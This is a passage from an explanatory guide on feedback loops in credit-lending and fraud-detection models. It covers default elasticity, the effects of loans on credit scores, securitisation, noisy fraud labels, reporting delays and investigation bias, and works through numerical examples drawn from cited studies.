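For the newest customers, who had held the card for 6 to 11 months, the rate cut had no detectable effect on default. They defaulted about twice as often as customers who had held it for more than two years. Castellanos and colleagues conjecture that new customers value the card more because they have fewer alternatives. New customers also have thin credit files, and models predict risk least accurately for such people. The experiment found no evidence that charging them a higher rate because a model predicts default makes them more likely to default.

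These results give a rough estimate of the loop's strength, since each point of interest added about 0.083 points of default (2.5 divided by 30). Suppose a lender charges one extra point of interest for each extra point of predicted default, and its model wrongly rates one of two equally risky groups as 10 points riskier. That group pays 10 points more interest, which raises its default rate by 0.83 points and makes the prediction slightly self-fulfilling. When the lender retrains the model on these outcomes, the predicted gap falls from 10 points to 0.83, and after another round to 0.07. If the groups really differ by 10 points, the gap settles at 10/(1 − 0.083), or 10.9 points.

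Some other studies imply a much stronger loop. Economists compare them by elasticity, the percentage change in default divided by the percentage change in the interest rate. It is 0.20 in the Mexican experiment, and Castellanos and colleagues list four earlier estimates of 0.01, 0.27, 1.8 and 2.2. At an interest rate of 45% and a default rate of 19%, an elasticity of 1.8 means that each percentage point of interest adds 0.76 points to the default rate. The false gap of 10 points then shrinks only to 7.6, 5.8 and 4.4 in the first three rounds, and a real gap of 10 points settles at about 42. That last figure extrapolates a linear relationship much too far to be a forecast, but it shows why an assessor should not treat an elasticity from another country or product as conclusive.

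The calculation also assumes that the same people take the loan at any price. If safer borrowers turn down an expensive offer and riskier ones accept it, the lender's default rate rises even though the price hasn't changed anyone's ability to repay. The Mexican experiment can't measure this effect because its participants already had the card.

The effects of lending terms can also change over time. Doubling the minimum payment had no visible effect for eight months, but had raised default by 0.8 percentage points by the end of the experiment, probably because cardholders ran short of cash. After the bank returned everyone to the same terms, the people who had made the higher payments defaulted less, by about 1 percentage point in the long run, probably because they owed less, though this estimate is only borderline statistically significant. A lender that labels loans "repaid" or "defaulted"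 after two years would therefore conclude that higher minimum payments are harmful, while a lender that waits seven years would conclude that they help.

### What a loan does to a credit record

Each loan also changes the borrower's credit score, which the model will use next time. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, wrote the average change for a borrower with score x as

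Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)).

Here ρ(x) is the chance that someone with this score repays, c₊ is the number of points gained by repaying, and c₋ is the (negative) change after a default. They set these at +75 and −150, which gives

Δ(x) = 75ρ(x) − 150(1 − ρ(x)) = 225ρ(x) − 150.

The average score change is zero when ρ, the chance of repaying, is two thirds. A borrower with an 80% chance gains 30 points on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 15. Individual outcomes differ widely from these averages. Of ten borrowers with an 80% chance, about eight gain 75 points and two lose 150.

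The lender mistakenly refuses loans to group B, whose members would repay 90% of the time. According to the formula, loans would raise their scores by an average of 52.5 points each. Without loans, their scores stay the same while other people's rise.

To get the average change for a whole group, Liu and colleagues add up the changes over all scores:

Δμ = Σ π(x)τ(x)Δ(x),

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x and τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan. Suppose a group consists of five equal parts with repayment chances of 90%, 75%, 60%, 45% and 30%, and the lender starts with the best.

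| Share of group with a loan | Repayment chance of the last fifth added | Average change for that fifth | Average change for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 75% | +18.75 | +14.25 |
| 60% | 60% | −15 | +11.25 |
| 80% | 45% | −48.75 | +1.5 |
| 100% | 30% | −82.5 | −15 |

If a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, the lender breaks even on borrowers with an 80% chance of repaying. It will lend only to the top fifth of the group, and the group's average score will rise by 10.5 points. Lending to the next fifth as well would lose the lender money but would help the group most. If 60% of the group get loans, the group still does better than under the lender's choice, although the last fifth added are worse off on average. If 80% get loans, the group does worse than under the lender's choice, and if everyone does, its average score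 falls.

A lender usually needs a higher chance of repayment than the borrower does to expect a gain from a loan, because the lender can lose the whole sum but earns only the interest. Liu and colleagues proved that, under this condition, a lender that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average score. But it may lend to too few people, and rules meant to correct this can lead to too much lending.

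One such rule requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. If the majority group is large and most of its members qualify, the lender will keep lending to them and raise the disadvantaged minority's approval rate almost to theirs. In the table, that could mean going from 20% to 80% or more. Another rule, equal opportunity, requires equal approval rates among people who would repay. It often raises the minority's approval rate by less, but under some distributions of scores it makes the lender approve fewer of them than it would by pursuing profit alone, so neither rule is always better for the minority.

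Liu and colleagues tested equal approval rates and equal opportunity on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with separate repayment rates for Black and white borrowers. Equal approval rates lowered Black borrowers' average score when a default cost the lender four times the profit on a repaid loan, but not when it cost ten times that profit, because the lender was then more careful with everyone. Equal opportunity didn't lower the average in either case. The scores and repayment rates are real, but the effects of lending are simulated, because the study assumed that repaying raises a score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150.

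They also proved that a lender that underestimates how likely a group is to repay lends it too little, so a rule to lend more is more likely to help. For group B, almost any such rule would be an improvement. The assessor therefore first has to establish whether the low approval rate comes from low repayment or from a mistaken estimate.

The formula assumes that a refusal leaves the score unchanged. In *FairSense*, a framework for simulating such loops, She, Biswas and colleagues (2025) point out that refused applicants may apply to several other lenders, and that each credit check can lower their score. If a refusal lowers the score by 50 points, a loan is better than a refusal whenever 225ρ − 150 exceeds −50, which happens when the chance of repayment is above 44% instead of 67%. Most of the loans that looked harmful in the table would then be expected to lower the score less than a refusal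 would. Liu and colleagues consider the effect of a credit check small compared with that of a default, which is a reason to doubt a figure as high as 50. But refused applicants may also turn to worse loans. In the Mexican household survey that Castellanos and colleagues used, informal loans had an average annual interest rate of 291%, 86 percentage points more than formal loans, and were less than half the size.

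When nobody knows these numbers, She and colleagues suggest simulating many combinations of them to find which numbers most affect the gap between groups. The assessor can then focus on measuring those. A credit bureau can supply applicants' scores before the decision and two years after it. It is better to compare applicants who fell just above the lender's threshold with those who fell just below it, because they were nearly alike until the decision. Comparing all approved applicants with all refused ones would mislead, since the two groups differed from the start.

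### When lending more also pays the lender

The table counts every loan with less than an 80% chance of repayment as a loss to the lender. That is true of the first loan, but a borrower who repays it returns with a better score and may then be profitable. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, worked out when the profit from later loans is large enough that a fairer policy also costs the lender less.

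Suppose a lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default. It breaks even when the chance of repayment is five sixths, or about 83%. An applicant at that point earns it nothing on average. But if she repays, her score rises and her chance of repaying the next loan increases to, say, 90%. That loan earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average. She has a five in six chance of repaying the first loan, so approving her is worth about 0.33 in the next round. If she defaults, the lender refuses her next time and loses nothing more. If it had refused her at the start, lending to her in the next round would still earn nothing on average.

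Someone slightly below the break-even point costs the lender almost nothing on the first loan and brings nearly the same later gain as someone at that point. So when repayment raises scores, a lender that counts only profits and losses on its loans does better in the next round by lowering its threshold slightly. How far it should lower the threshold depends on how many applicants are near it and how much repayment helps them.

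Valdrighi and colleagues proved the result for a definition of fairness based on lowering the refusal rate of the worse-off group. They gave fairness a weight between 0, where the lender considers only its own losses, and 1, where it considers only fairness. They simulated 500,000 applicants from the same 2003 credit scores, with a loss of 150 points for a default and 50 for a refusal. At weight 0, the threshold for Black applicants was a score of about 655.

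| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weight below which a fairer policy was better | Threshold for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | about 550 |

In each row, every smaller weight was a poor choice after deployment because some fairer policy did at least as well for both the lender and the worse-off group, and better for one of them. The weights have no meaning outside this simulation, since they depend on the units it uses to count losses and refusals, but the thresholds are easier to interpret. When repayment added 75 points to a score, the lender could lower its threshold from 655 to 580 before its interests and the applicants' conflicted again, as they usually do, while the threshold for white applicants stayed the same.

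The result was different when fairness meant closing the gap between the groups. The lender could then also reduce the gap by refusing more white applicants, and it raised their threshold from about 600 to 700 as the weight approached 0.4. White applicants were 88% of the total, so the profitable customers lost among them outweighed those gained among Black applicants, and the lender did best with a weight of zero.

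A gain for the lender does not prove a gain for borrowers, as a case constructed by Valdrighi and colleagues shows. In it, a default lowers a borrower's credit score by 150 points, while repayment and refusal leave it unchanged, so scores can only fall. The lender measures its success by accuracy, which counts the refusal of a good applicant as an error. As it lends more to Black applicants, more of them default and their scores drop. It refuses them the next time they apply, and those refusals now count as correct. Its accuracy improves because its own loans have turned doubtful applicants into clearly bad ones. When the lender instead measured success by its profits and losses on loans, the same policy brought it no gain.

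Counting profit does not entirely remove the problem. Suppose repaying adds only 20 points to an applicant's credit score and a refusal leaves it unchanged. An applicant with a five-sixths chance of repaying loses about 8 points on average by taking the loan. The lender still gains, because it keeps the borrowers whose scores rose and drops those whose scores fell. An assessor should therefore ask for the later scores of everyone who received a loan under a relaxed threshold, including those who defaulted and never came back.

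The proof and the simulation cover one round of lending with assumed score changes. Both also require a different threshold for each racial group, which the law may forbid. They are good evidence against the assumption that a fairer policy must cost the lender money, but a particular lender can't use them to decide how low to set its threshold.

### Who applies next

All these calculations assume a fixed pool of applicants, but refusals can shrink it, and approved borrowers may recommend the lender to relatives and neighbours. Economists use the term "discouraged borrower" for someone who wants a loan but does not apply because they expect a refusal.

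In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) built a lending simulation in which past decisions affect how often people apply. It has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting characteristics from an American census dataset in which the men are wealthier. A group applies more often if it is wealthier than the population as a whole, and each approval temporarily raises its application rate. The increase is 0.3 at first and about 0.04 one time step later, in the simulation's units. A refusal adds nothing, so a group that the lender keeps refusing applies less and less. Men and women react in the same way, so the differences that emerge come from the lender's decisions and the men's greater initial wealth.

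One version of the lender had to approve equal shares of the men and women who would repay. The difference in approval rates soon fell to 0.01. But men were wealthier, so they applied more, received more loans and grew wealthier still. They eventually filed four times as many applications as women and received four times as many loans per person. The share of women who received a loan in a given period peaked at roughly 5 to 7% and then fell to 1.8%. The final wealth gap was 1,087, only slightly smaller than the 1,181 left by a lender that pursued only profit.

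This lender would have passed an audit of approval rates at every stage, because the rule protects only people who apply, and women were dropping out of the applicant pool. When Palit and colleagues penalised the wealth gap directly, the gap fell to 46.5, nearly everyone received a loan at some point, and the lender kept about two thirds of the maximum profit.

That comparison makes generous lending look better than it should, because a borrower who defaults in the simulation ends up no poorer than before. In the earlier calculations, making too many loans was harmful because of the 150-point penalty for default. The researchers also chose how strong the boost was, so the simulation shows only what would happen if applicants reacted this way.

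The evidence for the complete loop, in which refusals lead to fewer applications and then to a worse model, comes from simulations, both here and in the work of Pagan and colleagues. Palit and colleagues explain that better evidence is hard to get because the standard credit datasets are snapshots taken under a single approval rule, so they can't show how applicants react to a change of policy. A survey can count discouraged borrowers, but it cannot by itself establish that a model discouraged them. They may expect a refusal because of their own debts, or they may distrust banks in general. Even where refusals do discourage people from applying, the assessor must still check whether the lender retrains on the reduced pool and whether its predictions for that group get worse.

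A lender that has changed its approval threshold has the variation that the public datasets lack. It can compare applications from areas where the change affected many people with those from similar areas where it affected few. It should count applications per 1,000 adults as well as approvals per application. Suppose 100 of 1,000 adults in a neighbourhood apply and the lender approves 60, and two years later 40 apply and it approves 26. The approval rate has risen from 60% to 65%, but the number of loans has fallen by more than half.

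How refused applicants' neighbours and relatives react, having had no decision of their own, is better evidence of whether refusals discourage people than what the applicants do next. Someone who was refused may apply elsewhere the next day, while someone who got a loan may not need another. A refusal can therefore be followed by more applications than an approval, even if it discourages people.

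### When the lenders change

A model can also fail because the people who use it change how they work. Before the 2008 financial crisis, this happened to the models that predicted defaults on American subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. Lenders increasingly sold these loans to investors, a practice called securitisation. The investors saw a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value, but not what a loan officer had learned by talking to the borrower or questioning an appraisal.

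Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argue that lenders stopped collecting information that investors could not verify, because collecting it costs money and does not raise the price of a loan they sell. Borrowers with the same recorded features then became riskier, because lenders were no longer screening out the bad risks.

The lender with 1,000 applicants, whose officers checked bank statements without recording what they found, shows how large the effect can be. It accepted 100 applicants with poor files and 10% of them defaulted, so its model predicts a 10% default rate for poor files. If the officers stop checking and accept all 400 applicants with poor files, 82 of them (20.5%) default. For good files, the rate rises only from 4% to 4.7%. The applicants are the same in both cases, and the model still describes the old loans correctly.

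Rajan and colleagues found this pattern in securitised subprime mortgages issued from 1997 to 2006. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006, which suggests that lenders were using little else. They fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold fewer of their loans, and applied it to later ones. The model predicted too few defaults, and the error grew as securitisation spread. The error was largest for borrowers with low scores and large loans relative to the value of the house, for whom a loan officer's judgement had mattered most, and smaller for borrowers with fully documented income and assets.

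Falling house prices do not fully explain the model's errors, because it already predicted too few defaults on loans issued between 2001 and 2004, while prices were rising. When the researchers refitted the model as new data came in and added the actual change in house prices over the two years after each loan, about half the error remained. They also fitted a model to poorly documented loans from the early years and tested it on loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitisation had spread so far. The average error was close to zero, so the method alone does not cause the failure.

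This is measured evidence that the relation between recorded features and default changed, and the pattern fits the explanation well. It is weaker evidence that securitisation caused all of the change, because lenders did not adopt securitisation at random and default models have also failed in periods with hardly any private securitisation.

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in the published version of *The failure of models that predict failure*, stress that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the features investors could see, even when other facts about the borrower were bad. This is strategic adaptation by the lender rather than the applicant. It also creates a feedback loop. Investors and rating agencies relied on models that used a few recorded features, so lenders had no reason to look at anything else, and this made the features worse predictors. The rating agency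 Standard & Poor's raised its model's predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60% in November 2007, after lenders had already made the loans.

An assessor can look for the same signs wherever the people who approve loans do not bear the losses, as when a lender sells its loans or pays brokers by volume. The first sign is that recorded features explain an increasing share of the variation in interest rates, while borrowers with the same score get increasingly similar terms. The lender should also compare default rates by year of issue among borrowers with the same recorded features, separately for each broker or sales channel. A recession raises defaults in all channels. If defaults rise mainly where staff have stopped checking borrowers, the lender needs to restore the checks or record their results, because retraining alone will only make the model rate these borrowers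 as riskier.

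## Finding the payment and account fraud a model misses

A lender that refuses an applicant knows that the outcome is missing. Fraud teams often fill in missing outcomes without noticing, when they count a payment as fraud because the model blocked it or as genuine because nobody has complained.

Suppose 10,000 payments include 100 frauds. A model flags 120 payments, of which 70 are fraudulent and 50 genuine, and misses the other 30 frauds. A card issuer and an online marketplace both use this model but record its results differently.

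The card issuer blocks all 120 flagged payments and records them as fraud. It learns of the 30 missed frauds later, when customers report payments they never made. The issuer then has 150 fraud labels, and 50 of them, a third, are wrong. The marketplace's investigators check the 120 flagged payments and judge each one correctly, but the marketplace assumes that all other payments are genuine, so it mislabels the 30 missed frauds.

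| | True figures | Card issuer's records | Marketplace's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 100 | 150 | 70 |
| Frauds the model flagged | 70 | 120 | 70 |
| Genuine payments the model flagged | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Frauds the model missed | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Recall (share of frauds flagged) | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| Precision (share of flagged payments that are frauds) | 58% | 100% | 58% |

The issuer's records don't identify the false positives, so when it retrains, its new model learns to block payments like the 50 genuine ones. The marketplace's records don't identify the missed fraud, so its new model learns to treat payments like the 30 missed frauds as safe.

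The marketplace may also fail to recognise a better model. Suppose a new model flags 120 of the same payments and catches 90 frauds, including 20 that the old model missed, with 30 false positives. The marketplace has recorded those 20 frauds as honest payments, so it counts them as false positives. According to its records, both models catch 70 frauds and produce 50 false positives.

Firms usually mix the two practices. In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) describe how anti-fraud departments work, drawing on their experience at the travel site Booking.com. Fraud labels come from the firm's own investigators and from outside reports, such as notices from card issuers. Both sources are incomplete because investigators have time for few cases and overlook some fraud, and some customers rarely check their card statements (*On some studies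 of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues*, 2022). Tax and colleagues argue that when a firm blocks a payment automatically, it only suspects fraud, so it should not treat the payment as a labelled case.

### When wrongly blocked applicants become fraud labels

Many firms treat blocked cases as labelled. In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) say it is common practice to train new models on the fraud predictions of old ones. They simulated the consequences using more than 500,000 real online applications for accounts at a large bank, covering eight months. About 1% of the applications were fraudulent.

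They trained a first model on three months of applications, set its threshold on the fourth month and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this, moving forward a month each time, until they had four models. After the first round, they labelled as fraud every application an earlier model had flagged, plus the frauds it had missed, as in the card issuer's records. They set each threshold so that the model appeared to flag 5% of genuine applicants, a limit banks usually impose because wrongly accused customers may leave.

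A model's false positive rate is the share of genuine cases it flags. Pombal and colleagues measured fairness as the ratio of this rate between older and younger applicants. The rate stayed at 5% when measured against the noisy records, but against the true labels it rose from 8% to 30% for older applicants and reached 15% for younger ones. The last model was therefore twice as likely to flag a genuine older applicant as a genuine younger one. The paper says the gap between the groups widened, but the ratio's growth is uncertain because the paper also gives 15% as the younger group's starting rate. This is probably a misprint, since the text describes a threefold rise.

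A simplified calculation shows how the true false positive rate can climb while the recorded rate stays the same. Of 9,900 genuine applicants, the first model flags 5%, or 495, and the bank records them as fraudsters. If the next model flags the same kinds of people, the bank counts those flags as correct. The threshold then allows it to flag 5% of the remaining 9,405, or another 470. The true false positive rate is now 9.7%. It rises to 14.3% with the third model and 18.5% with the fourth, while the monthly reports continue to show 5%.

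Pombal and colleagues also tried a common fairness correction, giving each group its own threshold to equalise the false positive rates on the validation data. The gap in the true rates still tended to widen, because the validation rates were calculated from wrong labels. Discarding older training data, which many firms do to save storage, seemed to bring the recorded rate closer to the true one but widened the gap between the groups.

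This amplification occurred in a simulation. The applications were real, but the researchers labelled every flagged applicant as fraud and allowed no decision to be reversed. They also took the bank's own labels as the truth, although the bank may have refused some of these applicants itself. An assessor therefore can't use the experiment to estimate how fast the error grows at a bank where some customers successfully complain.

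A gap in false positive rates can also arise without a loop, if one group has more fraud. Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, use an identity that makes this clear:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here FPR is the false positive rate, p is the group's fraud rate, PPV is the model's precision and FNR is the share of frauds it misses. For the 10,000 payments, the false positive rate is 0.0101 × 0.714 × 0.7, or about 0.5%. In a group with a fraud rate of 4%, a model with the same precision and recall would have a false positive rate of about 2.1%.

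An assessor therefore needs each group's true fraud rate, which the card issuer's records distort. Suppose two groups each make 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent, and the model wrongly blocks 50 genuine payments in one group and 150 in the other. If the issuer counts those blocked payments as fraud and all the missed frauds come to light, it records fraud rates of 1.5% and 2.5%. Anyone who relies on those figures will wrongly conclude that the second group had more payments blocked because it had more fraud.

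Later researchers have tried to repair such labels. *Fair-OBNC* (2024) and *GFLC* (2025) test correction methods on account-opening fraud data for which the original labels are known. *GFLC* adds errors to the training labels and shuffles the applications before splitting them, so its test can't show whether a correction would keep working as errors build up from month to month. *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* (Kamalaruban, 2024) audited payment-fraud models on public synthetic data and found significant bias both in the service genuine customers received and in how well the models protected people from fraud. Removing gender from the features did not help, probably because other features were correlated with it. These studies improve the tools for a single round of the feedback loop but do not measure the loop in a working bank.

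### Missed fraud recorded as honest

Tittelfitz (2023), in *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise*, makes the opposite assumption, that missed fraud is the main error in the labels. He worked on fraud prevention at Amazon Web Services, where wrong blocks mattered less because customers could dispute them, and the firm could then restore the account and correct the label. Both assumptions may be realistic in their own settings. A business that loses access to its account has a strong reason to complain, while someone refused a bank account can try another bank.

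In his experiments, recording missed fraud as honest inflated the measured false positive rate by up to 190%. A firm that believes such a figure will raise its threshold and let more fraud through.

Using the model to correct its own test labels also makes its measured performance less accurate. Suppose a firm has marked only 70 payments as fraud but knows from sampling that there were about 100. It relabels as fraud the 30 highest-scoring payments marked genuine. Unless it excludes cases that investigators have cleared, all 30 will come from the 50 genuine payments the model flagged, because those have the highest scores. The firm now counts 100 frauds, all of them flagged, and 20 false positives. It reports a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of 0.2%, when the true figures are 70% and 0.5%.

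Tittelfitz proved that, among correction methods that arrive at the right number of frauds and make the same number of mistakes, relabelling by the model's own score is the worst because it gives the lowest estimate of false positives and the highest estimate of recall. He suggests splitting the training data into separate parts, training a small model on each and having these models vote on which labels are wrong. The small models' mistakes depend less on the score of the model under test, and in most of his experiments the estimated false positive rate was accurate.

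### Waiting for reports

Some fraud is missing from the records because nobody has reported it yet. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives measured delays for payments that Ant International, a payments company, handled in April and May 2026. The table applies these delays to the 30 missed frauds, assuming the firm has correctly recorded the 70 frauds it caught.

| Days since the payment | Share of fraud labels that had arrived | Missed frauds known so far | Apparent recall |
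|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 65.5% | 20 | 78% |
| 60 | 85.7% | 26 | 73% |
| 90 | 93.9% | 28 | 71% |
| 120 | 98.3% | 29 | 71% |

The percentages cover only labels that had arrived by late October 2026, so they leave out fraud that nobody ever reported. They still show why recall tends to look best for the most recent month. A manager who compares last month's 78% with an older month's 71% may credit a new model with an improvement that disappears by the end of the next quarter.

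If delays are stable, the firm can correct for them by dividing the 20 reports received within 30 days by 0.655, which gives an estimated total of 30 or 31. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that this fails when reporting speeds up or slows down. If a new phone app led customers to report 80% of fraud within 30 days, the firm would receive 24 reports and wrongly forecast 37. Early reports may also be unrepresentative, because customers notice some kinds of fraud sooner than others.

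Delay also makes correct flags look wrong. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a detection method that flagged 385 users who were not on the list of known fraudsters. The researchers sampled 20 of them and checked again about 15 months later. All 20 accounts had been closed, with case notes that pointed to payment fraud. At the time they were flagged, a standard precision calculation would have counted all 20 as false positives. But the sample is small. Even if 14% of the 385 users had been genuine, a random sample of 20 would have included none of them about 5% of the time. The closures also reflect the platform's own judgement, which could be mistaken.

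A firm that waits for all reports before retraining its model leaves out the newest data, which contain the newest kinds of fraud. Tax and colleagues describe a compromise in which a firm trains one model on investigators' findings, which arrive quickly, and another on outside reports, which arrive late but include fraud that the first model missed.

### How fraudsters adapt

When a system blocks a fraudster's attempts, he is likely to change his approach until something works, which is called strategic adaptation. Fraud then shifts from the kinds the firm catches to the kinds it misses, so the model gets worse even if it still predicts the old kinds accurately. Missing labels make this worse, because the firm keeps recording the fraud it already recognises but records the new kinds late or not at all.

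Pombal and colleagues simulated this in another experiment on the bank's applications. They assigned the applications to artificial groups of equal size with equal fraud rates, then added two artificial features that made fraud easy to detect in one group during training. In the test period, the features became useless, as if that group's fraudsters had adapted.

The researchers trained 50 models and looked at the five that would have performed best if nothing had changed. After the adaptation, these five caught less fraud, treated the groups less equally, and were no longer the best or the fairest models. They did worse than models trained without the two features, because they had relied on those features and failed to learn other useful patterns in the data. The researchers chose how abruptly the features failed, so the size of the decline is weak evidence of what would happen at a real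 bank.

Genuine customers change their behavior too, for instance at holidays or when the firm redesigns its payment page. Tax and colleagues observe that a redesign usually changes the data suddenly, while fraudsters tend to change gradually as they repeat what works and abandon what doesn't. The speed of a change can therefore be a clue to its cause, but coordinated attacks can also arrive within days. A new login check can also change the mix of payments that reaches a later model, because it removes some fraudsters first.

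Regular retraining may never converge on a stable fraud model. Perdomo and colleagues' proof that repeated retraining converges assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever the firm uses it. Fraudsters who learn from failed attempts violate that assumption, because the same model faces different fraud in its tenth week than in its first.

### Learning only from settled outcomes

Recent systems try to separate what a firm knows from what it has assumed. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) tests one on payments at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. A language model compares each payment with the customer's recent history and gives it a risk level from 1 to 5. The system blocks payments at level 4 or 5. Once a week, another language model studies past mistakes and proposes rules for blocking some payments at level 3 or releasing some at level 4. An ordinary program then checks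 each proposed rule against settled outcomes and rejects those without enough support. Each week's rules can use only outcomes from payments made at least two weeks earlier.

As in lending, the system gets no outcomes for the cases it refuses. The program therefore uses similar level 3 payments that went through and proved genuine to decide which level 4 payments to release. This form of reject inference assumes that the two levels are alike in the relevant respects.

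Tan and colleagues could test that assumption because every payment in their data had gone through, so the system's blocks were hypothetical. With the substitute evidence, the system caught 12.3 percentage points more fraud than an ordinary model that was never retrained. With the true outcomes, it would have caught 15.0 points more and chosen the same family of release rules. The substitute therefore worked fairly well, but the test left out payments that Coinbase's earlier checks had blocked.

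A new blocking rule also removes the evidence needed to judge it, so the program reviews every rule weekly. It does not drop a rule just because recent evidence is scarce.

The test covered nine weeks and 16,140 payments, 813 of them fraudulent. In the eighth week, a coordinated attack accounted for 206 of the 235 frauds. When each system blocked the same number of payments overall, retraining the ordinary model monthly raised the share of the attack it caught by 10 percentage points, while *SR-Fraud* raised it by 34.5. No outcomes from the attack were available in time, so *SR-Fraud*'s gain came mainly from comparing payments with each customer's past behaviour. Over the full nine weeks, its advantage over the retrained model was small enough to be due to chance.

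The two-week delay is based on Coinbase's records. At Ant International, more than a third of the fraud labels would still have been missing after two weeks, so another firm copying the design would have to measure its own delays first. The replay also kept the payment stream fixed, so fraudsters could not react to the new rules.

Han and colleagues compared two models in live use at Ant International, which ran its new model alongside the old one and let both interrupt the same small share of payments. Measured losses from chargebacks, which are payments that the customer's bank reverses after a dispute, were 37.7% lower with the new model. This result is based on outside reports rather than the model's own flags. It shows that less fraud by value got through, but it does not count the genuine customers whom either model interrupted.

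### Checking a random sample of approved payments

Outside reports still don't include fraud that no customer notices. A firm can look for it by having investigators check a random sample of unflagged payments, but the sample has to be large because fraud is rare. Of the 9,880 unflagged payments in the example, 30 are fraudulent. A random check of 500 would find one or two of them on average, and would find none about one time in five.

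The results also go out of date. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves that no number of old labels and current scores can guarantee a model's current error rate. The proof uses two situations with identical records to date. In the first, the model is right about every payment it handles automatically today, and in the second it is wrong about all of them. The firm cannot tell which situation it is in because today's outcomes have not arrived. To guarantee an error rate, it also needs an assumption about how quickly the risk can change.

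Deng's procedure makes that assumption explicit. The firm audits payments at random, waits for the results and calculates a cautious upper estimate of the error rate. It then adds an allowance for the age of the evidence:

upper estimate + L × average age ≤ limit,

where L is the largest daily increase in risk that the firm considers possible. It may approve payments automatically only if the sum stays within its limit. Otherwise people review them.

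In one example from online shopping data, the limit was 2% fraud among automatically approved payments. The firm had 6,643 audit results, including 85 frauds, and the results were 15.2 days old on average. The upper estimate of the fraud rate was 1.906%, so the system could approve 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments, assuming the risk had not changed since the audits. If the firm allowed for the risk rising by 0.01 percentage points a day, the estimate would increase by 0.15 points to 2.06%, and the firm would have to approve a smaller, safer set of payments.

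This choice strongly affects how many decisions are automated. Across the whole test period, the procedure automated 84.4% of decisions with no allowance and 5.4% with an allowance of 0.05 points a day. The firm can't determine the right allowance from changes in the scores, so it has to defend its choice on other grounds.

Auditing more payments can reduce the total share that people review. In the same data, with results arriving after three days, people reviewed 27.0% of payments when the firm audited 5%. When it audited 10%, they reviewed 23.2%, because the better evidence let the firm automate more decisions. At 30%, the share rose to 37.6% because the audits themselves took up the time saved.

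On both sets of ordinary payment data, the evidence was never strong enough to justify automatic blocking under Deng's limit, which allows at most 5% of blocked payments to be genuine. The proof is general, but these tests simulated the audits and delays on public datasets. Checking approved payments also doesn't reveal which payments were wrongly blocked. To find those, the firm has to investigate blocked payments properly or let a small random share of them through.

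### Signs of a hidden error

The easiest warning sign to check, which requires no fraud labels, is a month-to-month rise in the share of applications or payments a model flags while its reported false positive rate stays the same. This pattern may mean that the firm is recording its own false positives as fraud. In the simplified calculation above, the model flagged about 5% of genuine applicants at first and 18.5% by the fourth round. A real increase in fraud would also raise the number of flags, but it should usually bring more reports from customers and card issuers.

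The assessor should ask how many people disputed a block, how many won and whether the firm then corrected the label. If 20 of the card issuer's 50 wrongly blocked customers complain and the issuer corrects their records, it has 130 fraud labels, of which 30 are still wrong. A low number of disputes is reassuring only if customers knew about the block and had an easy way to challenge it. The assessor should also compare these figures across groups. If members of one group rarely complain, more of their wrong labels remain, and the next model will tend to block more people in that group.

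Fraud that a firm learns of only from outside reports shows what its model missed. The firm should count this fraud by the month of the payment, since counting by the month of the report mixes old fraud with new. It should also wait until most reports have arrived, which takes about three months at Ant International. A firm that has no such cases probably isn't matching outside reports to its own records.

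The assessor should ask which frauds are in the denominator of any recall figure. The marketplace's 100% is 70 out of 70, because it looked for fraud only among the payments its model had flagged. Adding the 30 frauds from outside reports lowers recall to 70 out of 100. The firm can make this check routine by recording whether each fraud label came from an investigator, a customer, a card issuer or only the model's own block. It can then report recall without the labels that rest on a block alone.

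## Checking whether past investigations decide who is investigated next

A benefits agency has time to check only a small share of the claims it pays. If it decides where to look by counting the frauds it found before, its records depend on both where it looked and where the fraud was. Tax authorities have the same problem when they choose whom to audit.

Suppose two groups of equal size, A and B, both have a fraud rate of 10%. Past investigations recorded 60 cases in A and 40 in B, perhaps because an earlier manager distrusted A. The agency now makes 100 checks a year, divided between the groups in proportion to the records. It finds 6 frauds in 60 checks of A and 4 in 40 checks of B. The records grow to 66 and 44, which is still a 60:40 split. After ten years they stand at 120 and 80, and the new data seem to confirm that A commits 50% more fraud than B.

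If the agency instead sends all 100 checks to the group with more records, it finds 10 frauds a year in A and none in B. A's share of the records rises from 60% to 64% after one year and to 80% after ten. The bias therefore grows, whereas it only persists when the agency splits its checks between the groups.

Dividing the frauds by the checks reveals the mistake, because 6 out of 60 and 4 out of 40 are both 10%. An assessor should therefore ask for this hit rate, the share of checks that find fraud, as well as the number of cases. Hit rates can also mislead if the agency checks the most suspicious members of each group first. Because it makes more checks in A, it has to go further down the list there, so A's hit rate will look low compared with B's. Checking a random sample from each group avoids this problem.

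### The urn model

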